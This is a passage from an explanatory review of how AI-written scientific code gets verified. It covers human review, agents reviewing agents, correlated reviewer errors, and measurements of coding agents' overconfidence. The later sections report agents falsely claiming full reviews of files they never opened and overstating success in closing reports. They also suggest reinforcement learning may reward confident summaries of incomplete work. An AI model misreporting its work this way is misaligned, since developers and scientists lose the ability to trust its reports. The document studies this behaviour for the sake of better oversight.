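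A hook can't judge whether an equation is complete. The laboratory's quality plan requires a human reviewer other than the person who directed the work to make that judgment. It does not accept an agent as a substitute, even one told to find faults in the work. The reviewer should also have the original session log, because Bhave and colleagues found that AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured the account of how the agent had reached its decisions.

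### A scale of trustworthiness without code reading

In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), Rory Barnes, an astronomer at the University of Washington, argues that verifying code may be replacing writing it as the slowest part of a project. An agent can write thousands of working lines in minutes, but a scientist may need days or weeks to be convinced that they are accurate and maintainable. Yet Barnes had agents write vaibify, a program for managing AI-assisted research projects, without opening a single source file himself. He relies on over 16,000 unit tests to check its more than 200,000 lines of code. Researchers who use vaibify are likewise expected to examine plots and data files rather than code.

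Barnes also proposes the PROOF Ladder (provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability), a six-level scale for rating how well researchers controlled and recorded AI's role in a result. His example is a deliberately simple calculation, which he stresses is not a forecast, of when waste heat from AI data centres would make the Earth uninhabitable. He puts the limit at an extra 60 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 30,000 terawatts in total. He assumes that processing one token, the unit of text that a language model handles, takes one joule, and that Google processes 10% of the world's tokens. Extrapolating from Google's published token counts, he reaches the limit in 2031, or in 2035 if he leaves out the earliest count.

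Barnes took the calculation to Level 3, the highest that vaibify supports. The table's last three rows describe what the higher levels would involve.

| Level | What it requires | The data-centre calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, tests that cover most of the code, and results that the researcher has approved | Barnes approves the plots and has vaibify generate the tests |
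| 2. Published | Public data and a statement of how the researchers used AI | Barnes posts the files on GitHub and in the Zenodo archive |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions for rebuilding the results, ideally byte for byte, which the authors have followed themselves | Anyone can rerun the calculation in an archived copy of Barnes's software environment |
| 4. Traceable | A public record from the raw observations to the figures, with all prompts and manual changes | Barnes would need the records behind Google's announcements and a full log of his prompts |
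| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis, built with a different AI agent, whose results fall within limits published at Level 2 | A second agent would write new code and arrive at a date within the stated range |
| 6. Attested | Public confirmation from independent researchers that they have regenerated the results too | Other groups would repeat the exercise and put their names to it |

Barnes says that even Level 6 does not mean a result is true. In his example, he chose 10% for Google's share "primarily for computational ease", and anyone who reruns the calculation will reproduce that guess exactly. The tritium model could have reached Level 3 even with a term missing. It could conceivably have reached Level 5, because the researcher uses the first publication as the plan for the second analysis, and the new agent could repeat the omission.

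Barnes's scale draws heavily on SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering. SLSA's highest level for source code requires review by several trusted people, but Barnes's scale doesn't require this at any level.

Barnes offers a partial answer to the problem with svb's tests. A "falsification test" deliberately breaks the code, for example by changing "less than" to "greater than", and checks that at least one ordinary test then fails. If they all still pass, they probably weren't checking that line. Barnes has more than 3,000 falsification tests for vaibify and reports that they regularly found errors his other tests had missed. They are less useful when the code and an ordinary test contain the same mistake, because that test may well fail when the code changes even though the answer it requires is wrong. Finding such a mistake takes someone who knows the right answer.

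vaibify could be useful to people who do read code. It monitors a project's files, and if a script changes after the researcher has approved its results, it marks the steps that depend on it as no longer verified. A similar record could show a reader which code has changed since she last looked at it.

### The cost of reading

Reading time is proportional to the amount of code, and agents produce a lot of it. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a program as long as STAR would take about 67 hours to read, and vaibify about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks. One reading isn't enough, because agents keep changing the code. Ferguson read svb at every iteration, and a full round of coding and testing could take as little as an hour. One expert can do this for a compact library but not for a program of vaibify's size.

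Bhave and colleagues acknowledge that the burden of review grows in proportion to the amount of code agents generate. Their main response is to accept less code. They count code as a defect if it adds length without improving what the program does, how clear it is or how easy it is to test, so reviewers can reject it. In the tungsten case, the agent recommended treating the oxide and the metal as separate regions with a boundary between them. The developer soon replaced this with one continuous region, which was simpler and still captured the main effects. The agents could find simplifications like this, but only when the developers asked for them.

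Experts can also use some of the time that agents save to read the code. One validation case took a developer about six hours with an agent, while a comparable case had taken an experienced contributor four or five days. At eight hours a day, the difference is 26 to 34 hours, which is plenty of time to review a handful of input files. The comparison is informal, and it isn't clear how much review the six hours included. The developer also had little prior familiarity with the physical model. Agents may let less experienced people do this work, but that doesn't increase the number of people who would have noticed the missing term.

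Ferguson's rule is that people shouldn't build software, with or without agents, unless they are prepared to support and maintain it. By that standard, a team probably shouldn't release a program that is too long for any of its members to read. But his own practice was more flexible. For rustar-aligner and kuva, he relied mainly on checks other than reading the code.

In a long program, experts could realistically read the lines that implement the science, such as equations, unit conversions and cut-offs, and leave file handling and plotting to tests. The missing tritium term belonged in such a line, and the stray "greater than or equal to" in rustar-aligner was in one, although a tired reader could easily miss one extra character in 20,000 lines.

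## The case for letting agents check agents

An agent can read 20,000 lines without getting tired, and running one costs far less than a week of an expert's time. The third view is therefore that other agents should do most of the reviewing, and people should review only the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Martin Monperrus, who studies software engineering at KTH in Stockholm, argues against requiring a colleague to read every change before it enters a shared program. He draws on earlier studies of ordinary software and reports no new experiment.

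### The argument against mandatory human reading

Human code review does not scale. According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and those who submit it often wait more than a day for a response. Agents increase the amount of code each developer submits, but people still read at the same speed. As the queue grows, reviewers hurry and the review becomes a formality.

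People also have trouble finding agents' errors. An agent can write hundreds of lines of code that look plausible and fit together but contain a silent error. Monperrus thinks such errors are invisible to anyone who doesn't run the full test suite or exhaustively trace how data move through the program, and that only an agent can do the tracing systematically. A person reading the change approves it because it looks right and the tests pass.

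Monperrus also argues that agents meet every goal of review at least as well as people do. Reviewers are supposed to find defects, enforce a consistent style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. An agent can compare a change with the whole program and its history, rewrite code that breaks the conventions, and explain the result to anyone who asks. As agents catch more defects, fewer are left for people to find, but a person's time costs as much as before. He concludes that an independent agent should review another agent's code. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

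The point about scale is hard to dispute, and it is even stronger in science, where few people know both the code and the subject. The evidence that agents review well is weaker. Monperrus relies largely on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports on which the best agents resolved more than 70% of tasks by late 2025, but this measures how well agents repair code rather than how well they review it. The studies he cites on reviewing concern the quality of review comments, and a reviewer can write good comments and still approve incorrect programs.

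His plan also depends on agents asking for help, since people step in when a reviewing agent flags uncertainty. Monperrus concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would have spoken up. The overconfident estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected came from agents judging another agent's work, which is the job Monperrus wants to give them. To address this, he proposes training reviewing agents to abstain when unsure and requiring several independent agents to agree.

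Brent Pedersen, who wrote up the cyvcf2 project for OpenAI's field report, partly shares this outlook. He thinks people will almost certainly stop reading source code one day, just as they no longer read machine code. But he warns that developers who take no part in the work stop learning from it, and an explanation that an agent writes on request may not replace that learning.

### Real reviewers as the standard

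Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) reach a similar position in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, based on their own backlog of unchecked work. The two Purdue University researchers gave large groups of agents a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimisation theory and physical science, and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers and eight experimental programmes. If each took three days to check, one person would need about 160 working days to check them all.

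Proponents of agent review argue that it should be compared with human review as practiced, which misses most of the errors that experimenters plant in manuscripts. In their view, nothing a reviewer contributes depends on being human, but human reviewers do have two advantages. Their errors are less correlated with those of the agent that did the work, and they lose reputation if they approve bad work. A model from another developer can provide some of that independence, and a measured error rate can substitute for reputation.

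The comparison is fair, and for research software it favors agents even more than Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest, because the alternative to an agent's review is often no review. For example, the NMR scripts that gave different answers on different computers were public for five years before anyone noticed.

But even if the standard for people is low, agents may not meet it. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that whether they do has to be measured, and their own runs can't settle it. Agents found every error known so far in the material, including major ones, before a person had looked. No person separately reviewed the same material, so what the agents missed is unknown. Gusev and Bernal Neira also warn that models trained on similar data make similar errors and rate their own output too favourably. They had one developer's models check work produced with another developer's, which they believe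 reduces the problem without removing it.

In one project, an audit by agents caught an error that the agents' earlier checks had missed. The agents had built a program to prove limits on how good a solution to an optimisation problem can be, along with a checker for the proofs. They first reported that the checker had accepted proofs for 269 of 289 test problems. The later audit found that the checker had been accepting invalid steps. Only 188 of the 269 results held up after the repair, so 30% had lacked a valid proof, although none of the limits turned out to be false. A new run then certified 203. HelixForge's agents, by contrast, had trusted a faulty audit and damaged correct code.

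### What a full test suite proves in science

An established software project usually has tests with known answers, and an agent can run the whole suite more often than a person would have the patience to. Some scientific projects also have known answers. In HI.SIM, for instance, the agent could check its own work because the output had to match byte for byte.

New scientific code often has no such answers to test against. The agent that writes the code then also writes the tests, so a second agent that runs them learns only that the code does what the first agent expected. Hamdi and colleagues sometimes found the same error in both the code and its tests, and such tests will pass whether a person or an agent runs them.

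Data-flow analysis doesn't fill this gap, because it follows values through a program, and a term that nobody wrote, like the one missing from the tritium model, has no values to follow. A reviewing agent might have known enough physics to notice the omission, but the agent that wrote the code was also a current model and didn't notice it.

Two studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite found that automated review catches some kinds of error better than others. In one, automated verifiers with access to the execution logs detected nearly all the failures that researchers had planted in runs, but fewer of the inconsistencies between a paper and its code. In the other, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Both studies tested particular models, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

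Monperrus would keep human oversight where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. That exception may cover much new scientific code, because if nobody has written down what the right answer looks like, the requirement exists only in a scientist's head or doesn't exist yet. On this reading, his argument applies to ports and routine maintenance, although he doesn't draw that line himself.

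### Two agents take turns on MHCflurry

The fullest example of agents reviewing each other in OpenAI's field report involves MHCflurry, software that predicts which fragments of the proteins inside a cell will appear on its surface, where the immune system's T cells can detect them. Researchers use it to choose targets for cancer vaccines, among other things. Its neural networks ran on an ageing combination of the software libraries TensorFlow and Keras, and its developers wanted to move them to another library, PyTorch, without changing the predictions.

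Several attempts at the port had failed. In early 2025 Sergey Feldman of the Allen Institute for AI tried with aider, an early coding agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He gave up after a week and about 200 commits, having ported one component. He wrote at the time that such tools were naive "if you just let it tell its own stories" and that they needed constant questioning. He now blames the models more than the software around them, because the models' errors compounded too quickly.

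The successful attempt ran from late January to mid-March 2026. Feldman and his colleagues Alex Rubinsteyn and Timothy O'Donnell began with Claude Code alone. When subtle numerical problems persisted after a long period of work, they added Codex. One agent wrote and the other reviewed, and the two swapped roles whenever progress stalled. The agents changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

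Most of the difficulty came from networks that looked identical but behaved differently. The two libraries might pad the edges of the data differently by default, or get slightly different results from the same operation. The agents also made small mistakes when copying the network designs. The developers report that each agent caught errors the other had missed, and they conclude that "adversarial pairing" works better than a single agent.

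The developers, not the agents, had set the criterion for accepting the work: the old and new versions had to agree within a small tolerance on 315 combinations of a protein fragment and an allele (an inherited variant of the gene for the molecule that displays the fragment). The comparison covered every quantity MHCflurry predicts, including how strongly the fragment binds and how likely it is to reach the cell surface. The new version could load the old trained weights, so any disagreement had to come from the rewritten code.

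For this purpose, 315 combinations may be enough. A wrong padding rule affects almost every prediction, so even a small sample should expose it. But the agents also rewrote the code that trains new networks, and a comparison using old weights doesn't test that code. The developers describe no similar check for training.

The developers also found that agent reviews did not always bring the work closer to completion and could lead the writing agent to make needless additions, which introduced new bugs. A reviewer told to look for problems will usually find something to criticize, and the writing agent tends to respond by adding code. It took "a great deal of questioning and sanity checking by a human" to bring the predictions into near agreement.

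The developers released MHCflurry 2.2.0, and users have adopted it without trouble. It is less clear how much pairing Claude Code with Codex contributed. The models were much better than those of early 2025, and the developers added Codex partway through, so nobody knows whether Claude Code would have succeeded alone with more time or a fresh start. The developers say only that alternating roles "seemed to" restart progress.

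A change to cyvcf2, the library for reading genetic variants, relied on a build tool that the maintainers didn't know well, so they had additional agents review it alongside human reviewers. According to Pedersen, the human and agent reviewers found several small checks to add. That suggests agents can play a modest role by filling gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, but he doesn't record which reviewers found which checks.

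### How much a second reviewer adds

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of the errors, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so out of 100 errors, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 that the first misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, and the second reviewer catches only 10 or 11 of the 30.

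Even reviewers with nothing in common will tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% overall instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent. Choosing a model from another company doesn't remove this source of correlation. For example, a term missing from the source paper is hard to notice for every reviewer who has only the paper.

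Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that together they were worth about two independent votes. The usual formula for equally correlated votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), gives a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

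Requiring every agent to approve, as Monperrus suggests, also increases false alarms. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of correct changes, at least one reviewer will object to 19% of them. In MHCflurry, responding to reviews was one way new bugs got in.

### The same model or a different one

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which model reviews the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Either the same model or the other one then read the problem and the draft and returned a final program. The reviewer could not run code, so the experiment measures review by reading alone.

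| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved, of 116 | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 83 | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 106 | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Codex's drafts failed on 33 problems. Claude fixed 26 of these, but Codex fixed 21 when it reviewed its own drafts, so self-review achieved most of the gain. Claude's drafts failed on only ten problems, and each reviewer fixed three. Codex's review of Claude's drafts did more harm than good, because it also broke 13 correct solutions.

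Claude's review helped Codex, but Codex's review did not help Claude, so a difference between models is not enough. The results fit a simpler explanation, that a review helps when the reviewer is at least as capable as the writer. Review can also be a poor use of money, since Claude alone solved more problems than Codex with Claude's review, at about half the cost. However, these were short problems with exact answers, and a reviewer that could run the code might have noticed that it was breaking a correct solution.

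Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the overlap between reviewers directly. Song planted 150 errors in ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two versions of Google's Gemini then reviewed them in various ways over 900 sessions. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, compared with 56.7% for one review by Claude and one by another model.

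Of the errors that at least one of two Claude sessions found, both found 52%. For sessions by different models, this overlap was 37 to 46%. If the 52% and the 42.7% describe the same pairs of sessions, each session found about a third of the errors, and the correlation between their misses was a little over 0.5. The correlation in the worked example is therefore realistic, at least for two sessions of the same model.

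Even so, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. Song therefore can't tell whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. The smallest Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A fresh Claude session scored higher than the outside models on the code items, but not on the tutorials and scripts.

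The data also warrant some caution. Song works alone and kept no raw output for Claude's sessions. He excluded one set of those sessions because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved the files. The scoring matched locations and keywords, so it may have missed some valid findings. But the best pair left more than 40% of the planted errors unmatched, and neither experiment suggests that two agents are enough to catch nearly everything.

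Other evidence suggests that better models may not make better panels. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so the figure may not apply to code, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

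Seeing earlier conclusions may also influence a reviewing agent. In an earlier pilot, Song passed work from one agent to a verifier and then to a director, and the later agents only confirmed the earlier conclusions they were shown. The pilot was small and has not been peer reviewed, but it suggests a precaution that takes very little effort, which is to give the reviewing agent the code, the specification and the test data, but withhold the coding agent's statement that everything works.

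### Checking the checkers by sample

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose measuring how good agent review is by having experts check a random sample of the work that agents have approved, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then hand over a type of work to agents once they do no worse than people, and take it back if a later audit shows otherwise.

Having experts check a random sample of programs would replace argument about the error rate with measurement, but it takes a fair amount of expert work. If experts check 60 randomly chosen programs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 programs, again with no errors found. Both figures assume that the experts notice every error in the programs they check. If they notice only half, the limits roughly double.

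Sampling therefore suits organisations that approve thousands of similar changes. A laboratory that ports one package has nothing to sample from, so it would have to rely on an error rate that somebody else measured on different code.

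## How far coding agents overestimate their own success

Most measurements of how well agents judge their own work come from ordinary software tasks, so a laboratory that uses an existing error rate will usually be relying on one from outside science. The most direct measurement comes from an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues.

### One hundred software tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real programs. A solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files, and automatic tests decide whether it works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. Because both agents ran the same model, the gap between estimated and actual success can't come from a weak model judging a strong one.

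Some judges saw only the task description and the existing code, before any work began. Others followed a run in progress and gave estimates when the worker had used 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Others received the finished patch and were asked either simply to assess it or to look for bugs first. The judges could read and search files but could not run code.

The table gives the average estimates, with the AUROC (0.5 for chance, 1.0 for a perfect ranking) in brackets.

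| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate of the chance of success exceeded the model's actual success rate by at least 20 points. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. Gemini's judges gave an average estimate of 99% before any work began, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others.

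For all three models, judges that saw only the task were slightly better at ranking successes above failures than judges that also saw the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from what makes the task hard. One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The judge that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the worker would need the exact name of a setting in another program. The judge that also saw the patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

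The difference in ranking is small, though. GPT's AUROCs were 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70). If seeing the patch made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all go in this direction one time in eight. The result is worth testing in a larger experiment, but it is too weak to base a review process on.

The judges' confidence fell during the run. GPT's average went from 67% at the first checkpoint to 47% at the last, and Claude's went from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop doesn't show that the agent realised it was in trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points against 38. A supervisor who stopped Claude's runs when confidence dropped would have been at least as likely to stop a successful run as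 a failing one. Gemini may be a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run, but with only 22 successes that could be chance.

Asking the judge to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. For ordinary judges, 72% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher, and the instruction cut this to 45%. The instruction worked well on a failed patch that was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results on OpenLibrary, a book catalogue. An ordinary judge saw a tidy one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting judge followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and estimated 25%.

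The instruction to look for bugs affected the models differently. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so its estimates were lower overall but barely better at separating the two. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates would have calibrated it better. Claude lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini by 5 and 18. This suggests that both detected some real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. Even with the instruction, Claude expected to succeed on 47% of tasks and succeeded on 27%.

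Before the work began, the judges from all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. This is a concern for teams that treat agreement among models from three companies as confirmation. When the judges looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

Separate judges gave these verdicts, and no worker judged a run it had just finished. A working agent can usually run the program and some tests before it reports success. This might make it better informed than the judges here, or it might falsely reassure the agent, as in Hamdi and colleagues' finite element runs, where the agents' own tests often covered too little.

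### If the benchmark is wrong

The comparison depends on the benchmark correctly deciding which patches worked. According to OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading. If a test rejects correct patches, a judge who approved them was right, and part of the measured overconfidence comes from errors in the benchmark.

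A simple calculation limits how large that part could be. Suppose that exactly 30 of the 100 sampled tasks are broken, that GPT failed the tests on all 30 even though its patches were correct, and that the tests were right about the other 70. GPT would then have 35 + 30 = 65 true successes. A second calculation makes no assumption about whether the 30 patches were correct. It counts only the sound tasks, which gives GPT 35 successes in 70 tasks, or 50%.

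| Model | Estimate after the work | Measured success | If all broken tasks hid successes | If broken tasks are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 39% |

Even in the first case, all three models stay overconfident. But GPT's gap shrinks to eight points and Claude's to four, and a sample of 100 tasks could produce gaps of that size by chance. Only Gemini's gap stays large. So the broken tasks could in principle explain most of the overconfidence measured in GPT and Claude.

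That extreme is very unlikely. Some broken tasks have the opposite fault: their tests check too little and accept incorrect patches. NeuronFeed, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI's human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of tasks. Correcting it would lower the success rates and widen the gap. A patch for a vague task can also be wrong, because agents can misread vague requests as well as clear ones. And some of the broken tasks can be passed. NeuronFeed reports that the best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark eight months after the first results. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, although The Decoder notes that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

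The second calculation is fairer, though it still favours the models because it assumes they passed none of the broken tasks. If the judges' estimates averaged about the same for the sound tasks as for the whole set, the remaining gap is at least 22 points for each model. Both calculations assume that exactly 30% of the sampled tasks were broken, as in the audit, but a random sample of 100 could easily include 25 or 35 broken ones.

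These tasks involve web browsers, library catalogues and other ordinary programs, and none is scientific. A task counts as solved when its tests pass. Kaddour and colleagues list scientific work among the areas their results may not cover, because it often lacks an agreed standard of success. Their figures are good evidence that these models overrated their chances on hard software tasks, but a biologist can't expect to correct an agent's estimate for an aligner by subtracting 38 points.

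### Confidence in unfamiliar languages

The gaps may be larger in specialised work. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests six language models for the same pattern, using mostly multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The researchers measured overconfidence the same way Kaddour and colleagues did.

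Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their scores the most, while GPT-4o's estimates were closer to its real score. Models were also overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, but roughly calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

Much of this could be a statistical effect of confidence that doesn't change with skill. As an invented example, suppose a model states 80% confidence in every language. If it answers 90% of Python questions and 50% of COBOL questions correctly, it is underconfident by 10 points in Python and overconfident by 30 in COBOL. The researchers acknowledge that the human effect may also be purely statistical.

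The paper's statistics also need care. One passage concludes that overestimation is higher for the better-performing models and languages, which contradicts the paper's main finding. The correlations there compare two kinds of stated confidence, so they don't measure confidence against accuracy. The same table lists identical figures for the 37 languages and the six models, including a *p*-value of about two in a hundred million. Six models can't produce a *p*-value that small, so somebody probably copied the row. The plots of confidence and accuracy are better evidence than the correlations, but they come from older models that answered short questions without tools.

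It matters little to a reviewer whether the cause is psychological or statistical. If an agent sounds equally sure about everything, its confidence is most misleading on the tasks it does worst, which are likely to include those involving a laboratory's file format or an obscure statistical method. Kaddour and colleagues' results fit this pattern only loosely. Gemini had the lowest success rate and was the most overconfident, but Claude succeeded less often than GPT and was less overconfident.

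### Agents that ignore their own results

The evidence from scientific tasks covers how agents handle results, but does not include agents' stated probabilities of success. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks were computing jobs with a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses to work out, for example, which ions a solution contained.

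They then had a language model label each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of mind and so on, and trace which steps depended on which. The sample contained 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 68% of them, the agent obtained a result at least once and did not use it. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

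An agent that ignores a contrary result will probably report success with more confidence than it should. The *PRBench* agents ignored such a result when they accepted zero output from a physics script. But the final answer can still be right. Agents ignored evidence more often in the computing jobs (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven tasks (60%), yet did better at the former. When the procedure is known, an agent can often ignore an intermediate result and still finish correctly. Ignoring a result is more dangerous when it is the only sign that the procedure was wrong.

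Better instructions didn't fix this. Ríos-García and colleagues gave some agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which helped with computing tasks. On the harder tasks, the agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. The software around the model mattered much less than the model itself.

The experiment used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS, all of which newer models have overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the runs, including its own. Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that agents are best suited to well-defined tasks "where we know exactly what we want". Porting code that has a reference implementation fits that description, but building a new model of tritium trapping doesn't.

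### False claims in final reports

Developers seldom ask an agent for a probability, but they do read its closing message, so false statements there are a more practical measure of overconfidence. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%).

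"Unfaithful" covers both false claims and claims that went beyond the evidence, so 37% is not the share of programs that failed. Even a wrong count of files makes a report unfaithful. The study's accuracy figures for an automatic detector imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful. Reports contained nearly six checkable claims on average, so if the unfaithful claims were scattered at random, about 70% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share was 37%, so the unfaithful claims must be concentrated in a minority of reports. A developer who finds one false statement in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

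Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that an agent had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Overstated success accounted for 69% of them. In 56 cases, the agent had treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a simulated service, found that it started in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. It hung when the user tried it with the real service. These cases overrepresent faults that users notice easily, such as a hanging plugin, compared with less visible ones, such as a wrong coefficient.

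*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, describes a case in which a developer asked the agent to check its work. The agent reviewed the work item by item and reported that all ten tasks were in place and the feature worked. The developer tried it and immediately got an error because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

An agent's admission of failure seems to be much more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the records. In all nine reports that contained unsupported claims, the builder said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which a builder admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record, though with so few cases the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%.

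In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve recent models to review sets of files, such as a billing program or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within the amount of text the models could handle. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's input.

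Even by that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a full review. In 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

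The rates are specific to this test. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files larger and more complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models. More generally, an agent can be wrong about something as simple as which files it opened, and a reviewer can check that against the log without knowing any science.

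### Possible causes

Kaddour and colleagues' results count against the suggestion that agents are overconfident mainly because they defend work they have already done, as people often do. The judges were overconfident before any work existed, and they hadn't written the patches. Seeing a patch raised GPT's average estimate by only a few points and lowered those of the other two models. Confidence also fell during the runs, when a tendency to defend their own work should have kept it up.

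In a smaller test on 25 tasks, models judged their own and each other's patches. Both GPT and Gemini preferred GPT's patches. GPT gave its own 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT did succeed more often, so both judges may partly have been recognising better work rather than favouring their own. Commitment could still matter within a single long session, where the agent reporting on the work has its own earlier claims in front of it, but these experiments didn't test that.

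Pressure to complete the task may also contribute. Ewels blamed this when RustQC's agent excused its deviations, but he was inferring a motive from behaviour. The file-review experiment offers some indirect support, since false claims became common only once the reviews were long and tedious. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, which is not the pattern we would expect if they were cutting corners near the end of a job. Nobody told the agents to hurry, and a proper test would vary the task's length while keeping its difficulty the same.

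Training is the most widely discussed cause. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt often gets a single score at the end, for instance for passing a set of tests or satisfying a grader that reads the result. If a confident summary of incomplete work earns a higher score than an honest one, training will favour confident summaries. A score that depends only on the tests also doesn't penalise false statements in the closing message.

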